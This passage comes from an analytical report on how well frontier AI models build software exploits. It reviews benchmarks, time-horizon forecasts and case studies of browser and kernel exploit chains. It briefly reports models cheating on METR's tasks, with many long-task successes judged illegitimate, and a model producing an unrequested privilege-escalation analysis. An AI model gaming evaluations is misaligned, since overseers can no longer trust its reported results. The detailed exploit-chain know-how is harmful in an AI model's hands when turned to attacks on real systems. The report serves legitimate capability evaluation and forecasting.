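Controlled tests give several models the same vulnerabilities, tools and limits, and usually use a program to measure how far each one gets. They help answer two disputed questions: whether models can build every kind of link in an exploit chain, and whether they invent techniques or only apply known ones. The most useful tests are recent. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, explains in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that the best models had nearly reached the maximum score on many older hacking tests, which hid the differences between them.

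### ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench, published in May 2026, uses 41 V8 vulnerabilities that Google had already fixed. The model gets 300 turns per vulnerability, and each turn consists of some reasoning and one tool call. The 16 graded steps fall into five tiers: reaching the flawed code, triggering the flaw, gaining primitives inside V8's memory sandbox, gaining primitives outside it, and finally running code of the model's own.

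The grading is hard to cheat. The grader checks a primitive by hiding a random value in memory and seeing whether the exploit can find it, then repeats the check with the memory arranged differently. Lee and Brumley found that none of the 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address earned credit.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports the most widely quoted results. With coaching, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 of 16 steps and ran its own code on 21 of the 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 steps and did so on two. Without coaching, Mythos Preview's average fell only slightly, to 9.55.

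A program sends the "nudges" automatically and they contain no technical advice, although The Decoder describes this coaching as occasional human hints. One nudge is a reminder to submit existing work, sent when a model has submitted nothing for 50 turns. Another is a warning that the model has used three-quarters of its turns, and a third is a request to continue, sent when a model stops early. Mythos Preview did only slightly worse without nudges, which means that it rarely had to be told to keep working. This result does not measure the value of an expert's hint, such as the four words that Calif's researcher gave Claude.

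Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the figure of 21 combines the runs with and without nudges. Lee and Brumley count 18 flaws without nudges and 16 with them. The table shows on how many of the 41 flaws each model reached each stage without nudges, in the best of three runs.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Primitives inside V8's sandbox | Primitives outside it | Ran its own code |
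|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

V8's memory sandbox stopped nearly every model. Mythos Preview had primitives inside the sandbox on 35 flaws and got past it on 21 of them, a success rate of 60 per cent. Lee and Brumley write that it got past the sandbox almost every time, but that is true only of those 21 flaws.

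Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the company ran the trials of its own models and gave the transcripts to Lee and Brumley to verify. This seems to conflict with the paper's statement that Anthropic was not involved in the measurements. Lee and Brumley published transcripts only for publicly available models, so outsiders can't check the Mythos Preview runs in the same way.

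### Why the paper is more cautious about public models

Lee and Brumley are much more guarded about the eight publicly released models than about Mythos Preview, which was not public. They conclude that the public models cannot reliably escape V8's memory sandbox, even when given a known flaw and its patch. Only GPT-5.5 ran its own code, on one flaw, inside OpenAI's Codex scaffold, in a run that cost $17.80. This shows that a public model can do it, but one success across 41 flaws is too little evidence to estimate how often.

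The second flaw credited to GPT-5.5 on the public leaderboard appears to come from a different set of runs. The Decoder's figures work out to $25 per attempt with Codex, while the paper reports $10.

Bugcrowd, a security company where Brumley is chief AI and science officer, said when it announced the test that GPT-5.5 bypassed the V8 sandbox on around half of the vulnerabilities. But in the paper, GPT-5.5 gained primitives *inside* the sandbox on about half of them (20 with Codex and 22 with nudges) and got outside it on no more than two in any setting. Bugcrowd seems to have confused the two stages. It sells AI companies environments for training models in security skills, so it benefits from interest in the results.

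The Decoder suggests that OpenAI could close the gap by spending more on computing, because the Mythos Preview runs cost about 12 times as much. But Lee and Brumley found that models that failed often stopped making progress well before their turns ran out, which suggests that they lacked ability rather than budget. This supports Pedhapati's view that automated exploit building needs a stronger model as well as more computing power.

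In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark*, Michael Price of the security company VulnCheck guessed that models would need two to four years to become really good at exploitation. Within months, Astra had its perfect score on ExploitBench, possibly helped by its training data. Price's forecast could still prove right, because he was talking about reliable exploitation at scale, which ExploitBench doesn't measure.

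### Firefox without its sandbox

Anthropic's test on Firefox 147 produced the largest gap between two models. Anthropic gave the models 50 groups of crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had found and asked for an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution in 72.4 per cent of 250 attempts, compared with 0.8 per cent for Opus 4.6. These percentages match the 181 and two working exploits Anthropic reported in April. The counts include every successful attempt, so several may have used the same flaw.

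The test ran only Firefox's JavaScript engine, in a set-up that imitated the browser process that handles web pages. It left out the process sandbox and other defences, so each success was at most one link in an exploit chain.

In June, Anthropic tested models from a harder starting point. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave them 18 recent security patches for the same script engine, but no input that triggered any of the flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the flaws and built working exploits for eight, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 built two working exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each. Again, the models attacked only the engine, not the whole browser.

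### ExploitGym and the difference between 157 and 226

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 898 known vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each one, the model received a description and an input that triggered the flaw. It then had two hours to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have, and had to prove it had done so by retrieving a secret. Several standard defences were switched off in the main runs.

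Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 157 of them. GPT-5.5 retrieved it in 210 and used the intended flaw in 120 of those. In the other successful tasks, the model broke the target some other way. Usually it found a more useful flaw near the one supplied. More rarely, it treated the supplied flaw as unusable and searched for a different one.

The lower count measures how well a model can exploit a particular flaw, which a defender needs to know when deciding which fix is urgent. The higher count is more relevant to an attacker, who doesn't care which flaw works. It also reflects some of the judgement that experts say they contribute to exploit chains, because the model had to decide that one line of work was worse than another. But the targets were old versions of public software, and Wang and colleagues warn that the models may already have had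 information about other flaws in them. The higher count may therefore overstate what a model would achieve against an up-to-date target.

The 157 may be slightly too high as well. A model judged whether each exploit used the intended flaw, and Anthropic's runs relied on Claude alone for this. When Wang and colleagues compared Claude's judgments with those of human experts on 58 exploits, Claude had wrongly accepted two and wrongly rejected none. Wang and colleagues also say that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, but Cheng and colleagues say that every model had identical prompts.

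When Wang and colleagues switched on standard defences and repeated the tasks that each model had solved, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's fell from 120 to 21. On V8 alone, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 38 to 17.

Given six hours per task, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well beyond the second hour. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, or 17.5 per cent. OpenAI later reported rates more than twice as high for two newer models, Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, although it limited tokens instead of time and used slightly fewer tasks.

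### From a kernel crash to a useful primitive

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) covers one part of attacking a kernel, using a test called KEX-bench. Its 45 tasks are based on 40 known flaws in Linux and Windows. Each task requires one exact primitive, such as the ability to write a chosen value to a chosen place in the kernel's memory.

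The tests covered Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.3-Codex, and two models that anyone can download, Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 4 31B. The models had the patch and a description of the flaw. The table shows the four best combinations of model and scaffold.

| Model and scaffold | Linux: crashed the kernel | Linux: gained the primitive | Windows: crashed the kernel | Windows: gained the primitive |
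|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 21 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 15 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 17 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 17 of 25 | 3 of 25 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Most models crashed the kernel far more often than they gained control of it. A working example that triggered the flaw helped a great deal. Given such examples, Opus 4.6 solved 23 of the Linux tasks and 8 of the Windows tasks. The scaffold also mattered. With examples, Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 of the Linux tasks in Claude Code but only 10 in OpenCode, another scaffold.

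KEX-bench came out in September but tested an older generation of models, without Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. In the June study, Xiao and colleagues gave Anthropic's models 21 Windows kernel patches from January and February 2026, without source code, and asked them to go beyond a primitive and write exploits that gave an ordinary user full control. Mythos Preview crashed the kernel with 18 of the flaws and gained full control with eight, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 for each of the eight.

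Opus 4.8 failed on all 21. In several trials, it evidently had every part of an exploit, since it could read and write the kernel's memory and find the addresses it needed, but it couldn't combine these abilities to take control.

Each of Mythos Preview's eight successes joined several primitives, which is why Xiao and colleagues call them "full exploit chains". But each started from a single vulnerability and an account on the machine, so each would be only one link in a chain that began with a web page.

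Their results are impressive but don't support their further conclusion that a lone operator with no special expertise can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. Mythos Preview failed on more than half of the patches, and its Firefox exploits took about 12 hours. Specialists had also prepared the test machines and the automatic checks, though others could reuse that work.

### What the tests leave out

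In all of these tests, the model starts with a known flaw or its patch. None requires it to find flaws that get past several barriers and work out which ones can be combined. ExploitBench comes closest, because a model that gains primitives inside V8's memory sandbox still has to find its own way out. That step may not require a new discovery, though, since models in ExploitGym escaped the same sandbox by known methods.

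The browser tests also stop before the process sandbox. The controlled tests therefore support the claim that the best models can build the first and last links of a chain from a web page to the kernel. The evidence that models can also escape the sandbox and join all the links comes mainly from companies' accounts of their own work. These include the projects described earlier, which are XBOW's chain, on which experts worked, and the nearly unaided chains that OpenAI and Anthropic report.

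The tests also left out reliability and delivery. Lee and Brumley say they did not test whether an exploit would still work if the attacker was unsure of the target's exact version. In the Infosecurity Magazine report, Brumley warned against assuming that results on Chrome's engine would carry over to other software, such as web applications.

In one respect, though, the tests are harder than real chain building. A model in a test must exploit the flaw it is given, which may be impossible, while an attacker with several candidate flaws for a barrier needs only one to work. Suppose a model has five candidates for each of two barriers and can exploit 44 per cent of flaws, as Mythos Preview did in ExploitBench without nudges. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one working exploit is 1 − 0.56⁵, or about 94 per cent, for each barrier and about 89 per cent for both. With a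 success rate of 5 per cent, like the best result on Windows in KEX-bench without an example, the chance for both barriers is about 5 per cent.

Those figures cover only whether a model has the exploits a chain needs, and those exploits might still not work together. Attempts on similar flaws also tend to fail for the same reasons, so they are not independent. Still, a model that fails to exploit most flaws may be able to supply the links for a chain if it has enough flaws to try.

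### New techniques and new combinations

Some exploit developers doubt that AI can replace experts because they think exploit chains require invention. Whether models invent anything depends on what counts as new. A new technique is a previously unused way to gain a primitive or defeat a mitigation, and it would also work on other flaws. A new combination applies known techniques to a different flaw or in a different order. Almost every zero-day exploit is at least a new combination.

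Some cases fall between the two. Claude pointed Calif's researchers to an old theorem about computer arithmetic, but applying it to their problem may have been new.

Heelan claimed only new combinations for his QuickJS experiment, because the exploits relied on known gaps in the defences.

Calif describes one technique from its Chrome project as novel. It takes over the graphics process on Linux, where the defences are tougher than on Windows. Calif doesn't say whether a person or a model thought of it, but says its researchers tried to be the main source of ideas.

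In April, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview's exploits were not just "run-of-the-mill" attacks, a claim more about difficulty than novelty. The best evidence of invention by the model came a month later from ExploitBench. For one of the 41 flaws, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, but Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's two creators, had privately discussed the same plan with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information about the technique. People had therefore already thought of the idea, but the model appears to have reached it independently and made it work.

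Bugcrowd gives two more examples. In one, Mythos Preview produced the first exploit for a flaw on the type of processor found in most PCs. The other flaw had no public exploit at all, and researchers had failed to reproduce it for over a year, according to The Decoder. These results make it unlikely that the model copied a finished exploit, though a first exploit can still consist entirely of known techniques.

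ExploitBench's creators, Lee and Brumley, both describe the model as skilled more than original. Positive Technologies' vulnerability database entry *PT-2026-41417* quotes Lee as saying the transcripts were what he would expect from a "fairly competent" browser researcher. In Bugcrowd's announcement, Brumley ranks the model above most security researchers but below the very best.

### Whether exploit chains need invention

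Dang and Duong (2026) argue in *RCE in Ladybird* that known techniques can take a model far, even on software that nobody has publicly attacked. They base this on Calif's attack on Ladybird, a new browser engine. They say AI needs earlier examples of the kind of problem but not of the particular target. Fast script engines all have to follow the same standard, so their designers arrive at similar structures with similar weaknesses. Claude could therefore apply published work on Chrome and Safari to Ladybird. ExploitGym gives the argument some support, because all of Wang and colleagues' examples of models defeating the standard defences rely on established methods.

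Dang and Duong also give the best argument for the other side. They say three layers of defence in Safari would each have stopped the Ladybird attack. Software makers added such layers because earlier attacks had succeeded without them. If they block every known way to bypass a mitigation, someone has to invent a new one before exploit chains can get past it again. ExploitGym's results fell sharply with the defences on, which suggests that established methods are often not enough, although some of the flaws may have been too weak.

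Even if only people can invent techniques, that need not limit the number of exploit chains, because one technique can serve many chains and its inventor can explain it to a model. Suppose a specialist spends six months finding a way past a new mitigation. If 50 chains use the technique, that works out to about two and a half working days of expert time per chain. If the software maker closes the gap after only two chains, it is three months per chain. Invention is therefore a bottleneck only when defenders can shut down techniques soon after they appear.

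### Why novelty is hard to prove

Outsiders can't search companies' training data, so they can't establish that a model never saw a technique. ExploitBench instructs models to ignore any prior knowledge of a vulnerability, but this can't remove what they have learned. Lee and Brumley saw models recall general techniques, much as a human researcher would, but they don't claim to have ruled out memorised exploits.

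The 21 Windows flaws in the June study were disclosed after Mythos Preview's training data ended, so that data could not have contained finished exploits for them, though it could have contained every technique the model used. Models may also learn from practice, since Bugcrowd says it builds its training environments for AI companies from real vulnerabilities and exploits.

The public record of exploit techniques is also incomplete. Calif says researchers have published less new work on V8 since 2017 and 2018 because private techniques are worth money. A technique that looks new in published work may be familiar to people who sell exploits. Lee recognised Mythos Preview's plan only because he happened to have discussed it.

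Even public work is easy to miss. Dang and Duong believed that nobody had published an exploit for Ladybird, but the researcher who found the flaw before them had already obtained a fix and written up a full exploit. The fix was incomplete, and Claude had used the part of the flaw that remained. Dang and Duong don't say whether Claude could have seen the earlier fix or the write-up.

A better test would use a mitigation introduced after the model's training data ended. If the model bypassed it before anyone had published a way to do so, the model could not have copied an attack on that mitigation. Experts would still need to check whether the method was new or an old technique that the mitigation had failed to stop.

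## Whether longer task horizons predict chain building

A model that can build each link of an exploit chain must also keep the whole project on track. Researchers gauge this ability by the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Horizons have grown exponentially for years. If the trend continues, they will reach the months of work in a browser chain around the end of 2028, but XBOW built such a chain with AI in August 2026.

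### How researchers measure horizons

METR, a non-profit research group, publishes the best-known measurements of task horizons. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent tries every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to how long a task takes humans, and uses it to find the task lengths at which that chance is 50 and 80 per cent.

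Agents typically finish a task several times faster than people, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for 16 hours. METR also compares agents with people new to the project, such as freelance contractors, who need longer than experts who know the code.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures only hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the task times are experts' actual times for just over a third of the tasks and experts' estimates for the rest. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

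A third set of figures comes from Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus applied METR's method to 291 offensive security tasks with the help of ten professionals. The METR values in the table come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which quotes METR's data file as of 6 October 2026.

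| Study | Tasks | Latest horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 228, mostly software | Claude Mythos Preview: 17.4 hours at 50%, 3.1 hours at 80% | 129 days since 2023 |
| AISI | Hacking only, up to 12 hours long | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeed too often for a firm figure at 80% | 4.7 months, from late 2024 to February 2026 |
| Lyptus | Hacking only | About 3 hours at 50% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.7 months since 2024 |

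All three studies have few long tasks. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and Metavert reports that only five of its tasks are that long. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55.1 hours. AISI has six tasks of eight hours or more.

The newest models are also missing from METR's file. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, the model XBOW used, but the model cheated on some tasks. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counts cheating as success. METR considers none of these figures robust.

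Studies agree more closely on doubling times than on horizons. Peters (2025), in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*, found a doubling time of about five months for hacking tasks, but a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models of June 2025. At that pace the horizon would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, when the models in the Lyptus study came out, but Lyptus measured three hours. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. When METR enlarged its own set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR, 2026).

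AISI found that small token limits make horizons look too short. When Lyptus raised its limit from two to ten million tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex's measured horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. However, AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unofficial summary, indicates that Lyptus reran only the failed tasks, and a second try would raise the score somewhat even with the old limit. The summary also lists no task longer than seven hours, so the 10.5-hour figure is an extrapolation.

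Models have improved at longer attacks too. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the long attack scenarios and did worse when a task needed prolonged coordination. Months later, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of 11 such scenarios at least once, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and the model started with access to it, so the test measures persistence more than exploit building.

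### Extending the trend to a browser chain

XBOW's estimate of four specialists for six to nine months comes to about 4,000 to 6,000 hours of work. Going from a 16-hour horizon to 4,000 hours takes log₂(4,000 ÷ 16), or about eight doublings, and reaching 6,000 hours takes about 8.6. At four months per doubling, a model would have an even chance of doing the whole job 32 to 34 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, which is between December 2028 and February 2029. It would not have an 80 per cent chance until late 2029, because the 80 per cent horizon starts at only 3.1 hours.

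XBOW needed six days in August 2026. People directed that project, so by itself it doesn't refute a forecast about models working alone. But OpenAI says Astra built a browser chain with almost no help by early September, and if that is accurate, the forecast date was more than two years too late. Even starting from the highest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, 270 hours, the forecast would still require almost four more doublings, or about 16 months.

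### What a horizon implies about longer tasks

The forecast waits for the horizon to reach the full length of the job, but a model sometimes succeeds at tasks well beyond its horizon. How often depends on how fast its chances fall as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possibility, that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of human work. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task, then

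success = 0.5^(t/h)

A task twice as long as the 50% horizon is like two horizon-length tasks in a row, so the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Setting the chance of success to 0.8 gives t/h = ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.322, where t is the task length and h is the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise.

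Mythos Preview fits the formula less well. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 5.6 hours from the 50% horizon of 17.4 hours in METR's file, or 5.2 hours from the more cautious "at least 16 hours" that METR announced. METR's actual figure is 3.1 hours, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours. That interval includes both predictions, so this result alone proves little. But Metavert lists five other recent models, and their 80% horizons are also shorter than the formula predicts, at between about a tenth and a quarter of their 50% horizons.

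Ord gave up the assumption in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a reanalysis by Hamilton (2026), who fitted METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change during a task. It can be written as

success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original formula. When k is below 1, the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. This difference may mean that people are better at recovering from mistakes. With k at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Mythos Preview is 2.6 hours, much closer to the measured value.

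The table compares three formulas. The last column is for a task 250 times as long as the model's horizon, such as a 4,000-hour task for a model with a 16-hour horizon.

| Formula | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Success at 10 times the horizon | Success at 250 times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 32% | 0.1% | Practically none |
| Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 | 15% | 6% | About 1 in 185 million |
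| METR's type of curve, drawn through Mythos Preview's two horizons | 18% | 14% | About 1% |

Hamilton found that the falling-rate formula and METR's type of curve fit the existing data about equally well, but their predictions for a task as long as building a browser chain differ by a factor of about two million. Forecasters therefore can't use horizons measured on tasks of a few hours to determine how likely a model is to finish months of work in one go.

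The failure rate may also fall because the data mix easy and hard tasks. Ord pointed out in 2025 that such a mix would produce the same pattern even if the rate were constant within each task. METR's data contain this mix. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. This suggests that an agent building a chain will often do better by switching to another flaw than by trying the same one again.

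### Why a chain is not one long task

METR doesn't count a task as long if many people could do it in parallel. It treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, and it doesn't count searching a huge text for a few needles as a long task either. The hunt for vulnerabilities is a similar search, and it accounts for an unknown share of XBOW's 4,000 to 6,000 hours. The horizon only has to cover the longest piece of the project that can't be divided. If that piece takes a specialist two weeks, or 80 hours, a 16-hour horizon has to double 2.3 more times, which takes about nine months. If it takes two days, a model with a 16-hour horizon already has an even chance of completing it.

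Automatic checks shorten the pieces further, as in Pedhapati's hill climbing. Under Ord's constant-rate formula, a model with a 16-hour horizon would finish a 160-hour task about once in 1,024 attempts. With a reliable check after every 16 hours of work, it would need about 20 attempts in total, each at one 16-hour piece. Parallel agents can run these attempts at the same time, which is partly how XBOW fitted the work into six days.

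Parallel search would continue without people, because it needs only software and money. Most checks would also run without people once someone had written them, but they have to be hard to cheat. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. A person could catch such a false success before the next stage depended on it.

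It is less certain that models can divide the work themselves. XBOW's researchers divided it for their agents and also redirected the agents' searches. OpenAI says Astra got no ideas from experts in its browser test, and if that is right, the model must have planned most of the work. Hacktron's two attempts on Chrome give the most direct evidence of how much human steering models still need.

### Hacktron's two runs

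Mohan Pedhapati gave models similar tasks three months apart. Both times they had to exploit known flaws in V8 and finish by opening the Calculator.

| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol on its strongest setting, Ultra |
| Duration | One week | Three days |
| Tokens used | 2.3 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Cost | $2,283 | $1,596.89 |
| Human help | About 20 hours | "Limited nudges" |
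| V8's memory sandbox | On | On |
| Browser's process sandbox | Off | Not stated, and no escape described |

Hacktron's April post describes 22 sessions in which Claude tried 27 approaches that failed. Pedhapati split the work among the sessions and saved progress from one to the next. Eventually he chose both vulnerabilities himself instead of leaving the choice to Claude. Claude had already found one of them but hadn't identified it as the easier target.

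In July, the model and its scaffold did most of this. One tool was context compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the model's working text with a short summary when that text grows too long. The scaffold compacted the main agent's text 33 times, cutting it on average from about 263,000 tokens to 19,000. Hacktron reports that the agent kept track of the project because the summary had to hold only the outline. The agents had saved the details in files, including reports, test scripts and logs.

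The 74 helper agents did a similar job, since each could pursue one line of work without filling the main agent's memory. Older models had mostly used helpers to gather information, but this one gave them large pieces of the exploit to build. Pedhapati ran every helper on the same strong setting as the main agent, because a weak helper's mistakes can become false assumptions for the whole project. The main agent planned, rejected wrong results and joined the pieces that passed their tests. He was most surprised that the main agent usually abandoned a bad idea once the evidence was against it, which he had repeatedly had to do for Claude.

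The two runs used almost the same number of tokens, so a bigger computing budget can't explain why the second needed so much less help. The stronger model is the most likely reason, although the scaffold, the flaws and the version of Chrome also changed, and Pedhapati had learned from the first run. He had also set out the stages in advance.

Two other configurations stalled on the July task. GPT-5.6 Sol on its medium setting and xAI's Grok 4.5 got as far as learning memory addresses, but neither could read and write freely outside V8's memory sandbox. Pedhapati stopped them after 430 million and 458 million tokens, about a fifth of what the successful run used. They might have recovered with more time, and because he reports only one run of each, luck could explain some of the difference.

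Pedhapati calls the July result both a "full renderer exploit" and a "full Chrome chain", and the first description fits better. The process sandbox would normally stop a compromised renderer from opening the Calculator, so he may have switched that sandbox off, as he did in April. ThreatCluster's *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra Constructs Chrome Exploit Chain* (2026) says the Calculator opened "from a sandboxed Chrome renderer process", but Pedhapati's post doesn't say so, and the phrase may refer to V8's own sandbox.

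The July run is therefore good evidence that a model can stay coherent for three days while chaining several flaws inside one part of the browser. It doesn't show that the model could have extended the attack beyond the renderer or found the flaws itself. It also doesn't establish a 72-hour task horizon, because nobody has timed a specialist on the same task. Pedhapati now thinks exploit development is largely solved, but wrote in the same post that "the judgment stays human".

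## Whether limited access to the target holds AI back

XBOW, Calif and Hacktron all attacked copies of Chrome on their own computers. They could read its source code, pause it while it ran and restart it after every crash. Attackers often lack some of this access, for example when the target is a locked phone, a factory controller whose maker publishes no code, or a server that belongs to someone else. If AI systems need to inspect a target's code and running state, their results on Chrome are a poor guide to these cases, and people who can work with less information will remain a bottleneck.

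### What an exploit builder needs to see

Exploit builders use source code to see what a program is supposed to do, and a debugger, which halts the running program and displays its memory, to see what it actually did. They also want a copy of the target they can reset, usually a virtual machine that returns to the same clean state after a crash, so that they can change one thing at a time.

Netskope's *When Mythos Owns The Loop* (2026) gives a good example of how a debugger helps. Netskope, which sells network security software, gave Claude Mythos Preview a kernel debugger and the source code of two of its own Windows kernel drivers. Within a few hours the model had listed more than 40 suspected memory errors, and nine of them led to crashes that it could repeat three times from a clean start. In one case, an input that should have crashed the driver did not. The model examined the memory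 with the debugger, found that the input was corrupting unused memory, and adjusted it. Without the debugger, the model would have had little reason to think that its idea was right and only a detail was wrong.

On a remote target, a failed attempt may reveal only that it failed. Suppose an exploit needs a number with 1,000 possible values. With a debugger, the builder can read it directly. If the only feedback is whether the attack worked, finding the number takes about 500 attempts on average, and many of them may crash the target.

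### Whether attackers can practise on a copy

AI does seem to succeed mostly where it gets plenty of feedback. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* reports that Mythos Preview could use the source code, a running copy of the target, and debuggers. In Hacktron's attack on Discord, Claude received the debugger's output directly, and Pedhapati never touched the debugger himself. Netskope had concluded from work with an earlier OpenAI model that models start to be useful once they can test their ideas on working software.

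The usual reply is that attackers can get the same feedback by buying or building a copy of the target. Heelan's argument about offline search depends on this. For example, a thief may not be able to unlock a stolen phone, but the exploit's developer could have practised on an identical phone with a known passcode.

An attacker's copy of the target doesn't have to match it in every detail if the exploit can detect the differences when it reaches the target. IT-Administrator's *KI baut Zero-Click-Exploit für den Linux-Kernel* explains that Anthropic's October attack on Linux worked this way. The exploit made the server reveal where its kernel was in memory, and a failed attempt only broke the connection. But this approach depended on finding a flaw that leaked the right information, and many flaws don't leak it.

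The reply is weaker for a service that runs only in its owner's data centre, a server with unknown settings, or a device whose maker disables debugging in every unit it sells.

### Closed software on the builder's own machine

Missing source code is the mildest of these handicaps. Researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude models and existing tools to search for flaws in ten TCP/IP stacks, the components that let devices communicate over networks. They had the source code for some stacks and only the compiled program, which the processor runs, for others. According to Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices*, inspecting compiled software cost about six times as much and took roughly twice as long. The tools first had to reconstruct a usable version of the program, which can introduce mistakes and false alarms.

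Even at six times the cost, the automated inspection was cheap, at $935 in total. Confirming the results took longer, about 80 hours compared with ten for the automated analysis. The comparison covers only the search for flaws, and lacking source code could hinder turning them into exploits more or less than it hinders finding them.

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic provide better evidence on exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded on eight flaws in each of their tests, which was 38 per cent of the Windows kernel flaws, where it had no source code, and 44 per cent of the Firefox flaws, where it did. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) adds that the model produced its first proof of concept for a Windows flaw within 31 minutes. The two tasks are too different for the percentages to measure the effect of source code, but the model could clearly succeed without it. Xiao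 and colleagues write that the scarcity of reverse-engineering expertise, long the main bottleneck in building n-day exploits, "has largely fallen away".

The older Opus 4.6 did far worse on Windows than on Linux in KEX-bench, so the handicap may shrink as models improve. Windows is also one of the easier closed targets, because anyone can run it in a virtual machine with a debugger attached and Microsoft publishes the names of many of its internal functions.

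Netskope withheld even the names when it gave Mythos Preview two installed versions of its own Windows program and asked which security flaws the newer version had fixed. The model picked 12 of roughly 1,700 changed functions to pursue and confirmed four flaws by crashing the older version. The hardest took three attempts over three days. The model then wrote an unrequested analysis showing how three of the four flaws could give an ordinary user full control of Windows. This is a rare example of a model judging which flaws can be combined in closed software, but Netskope reports only the analysis, not a working chain.

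Anthropic's October attack on the Pixel 9 used a closed component in a working chain. Kumari reports that it combined weaknesses in open parts of Android with others in Google Play services, whose code Google keeps private. Clubic's *Claude a réussi à pirater Chrome, Safari et Android* confirms that the model had reverse-engineering tools for such software. The researchers also had a real Pixel 9 to test on, which gave them far more access to the phone than a thief would have. The October attack on Windows is weaker evidence because it only crashed the machine, which is the easiest outcome to observe and doesn't require control of the closed code.

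### Servers and devices that reveal little

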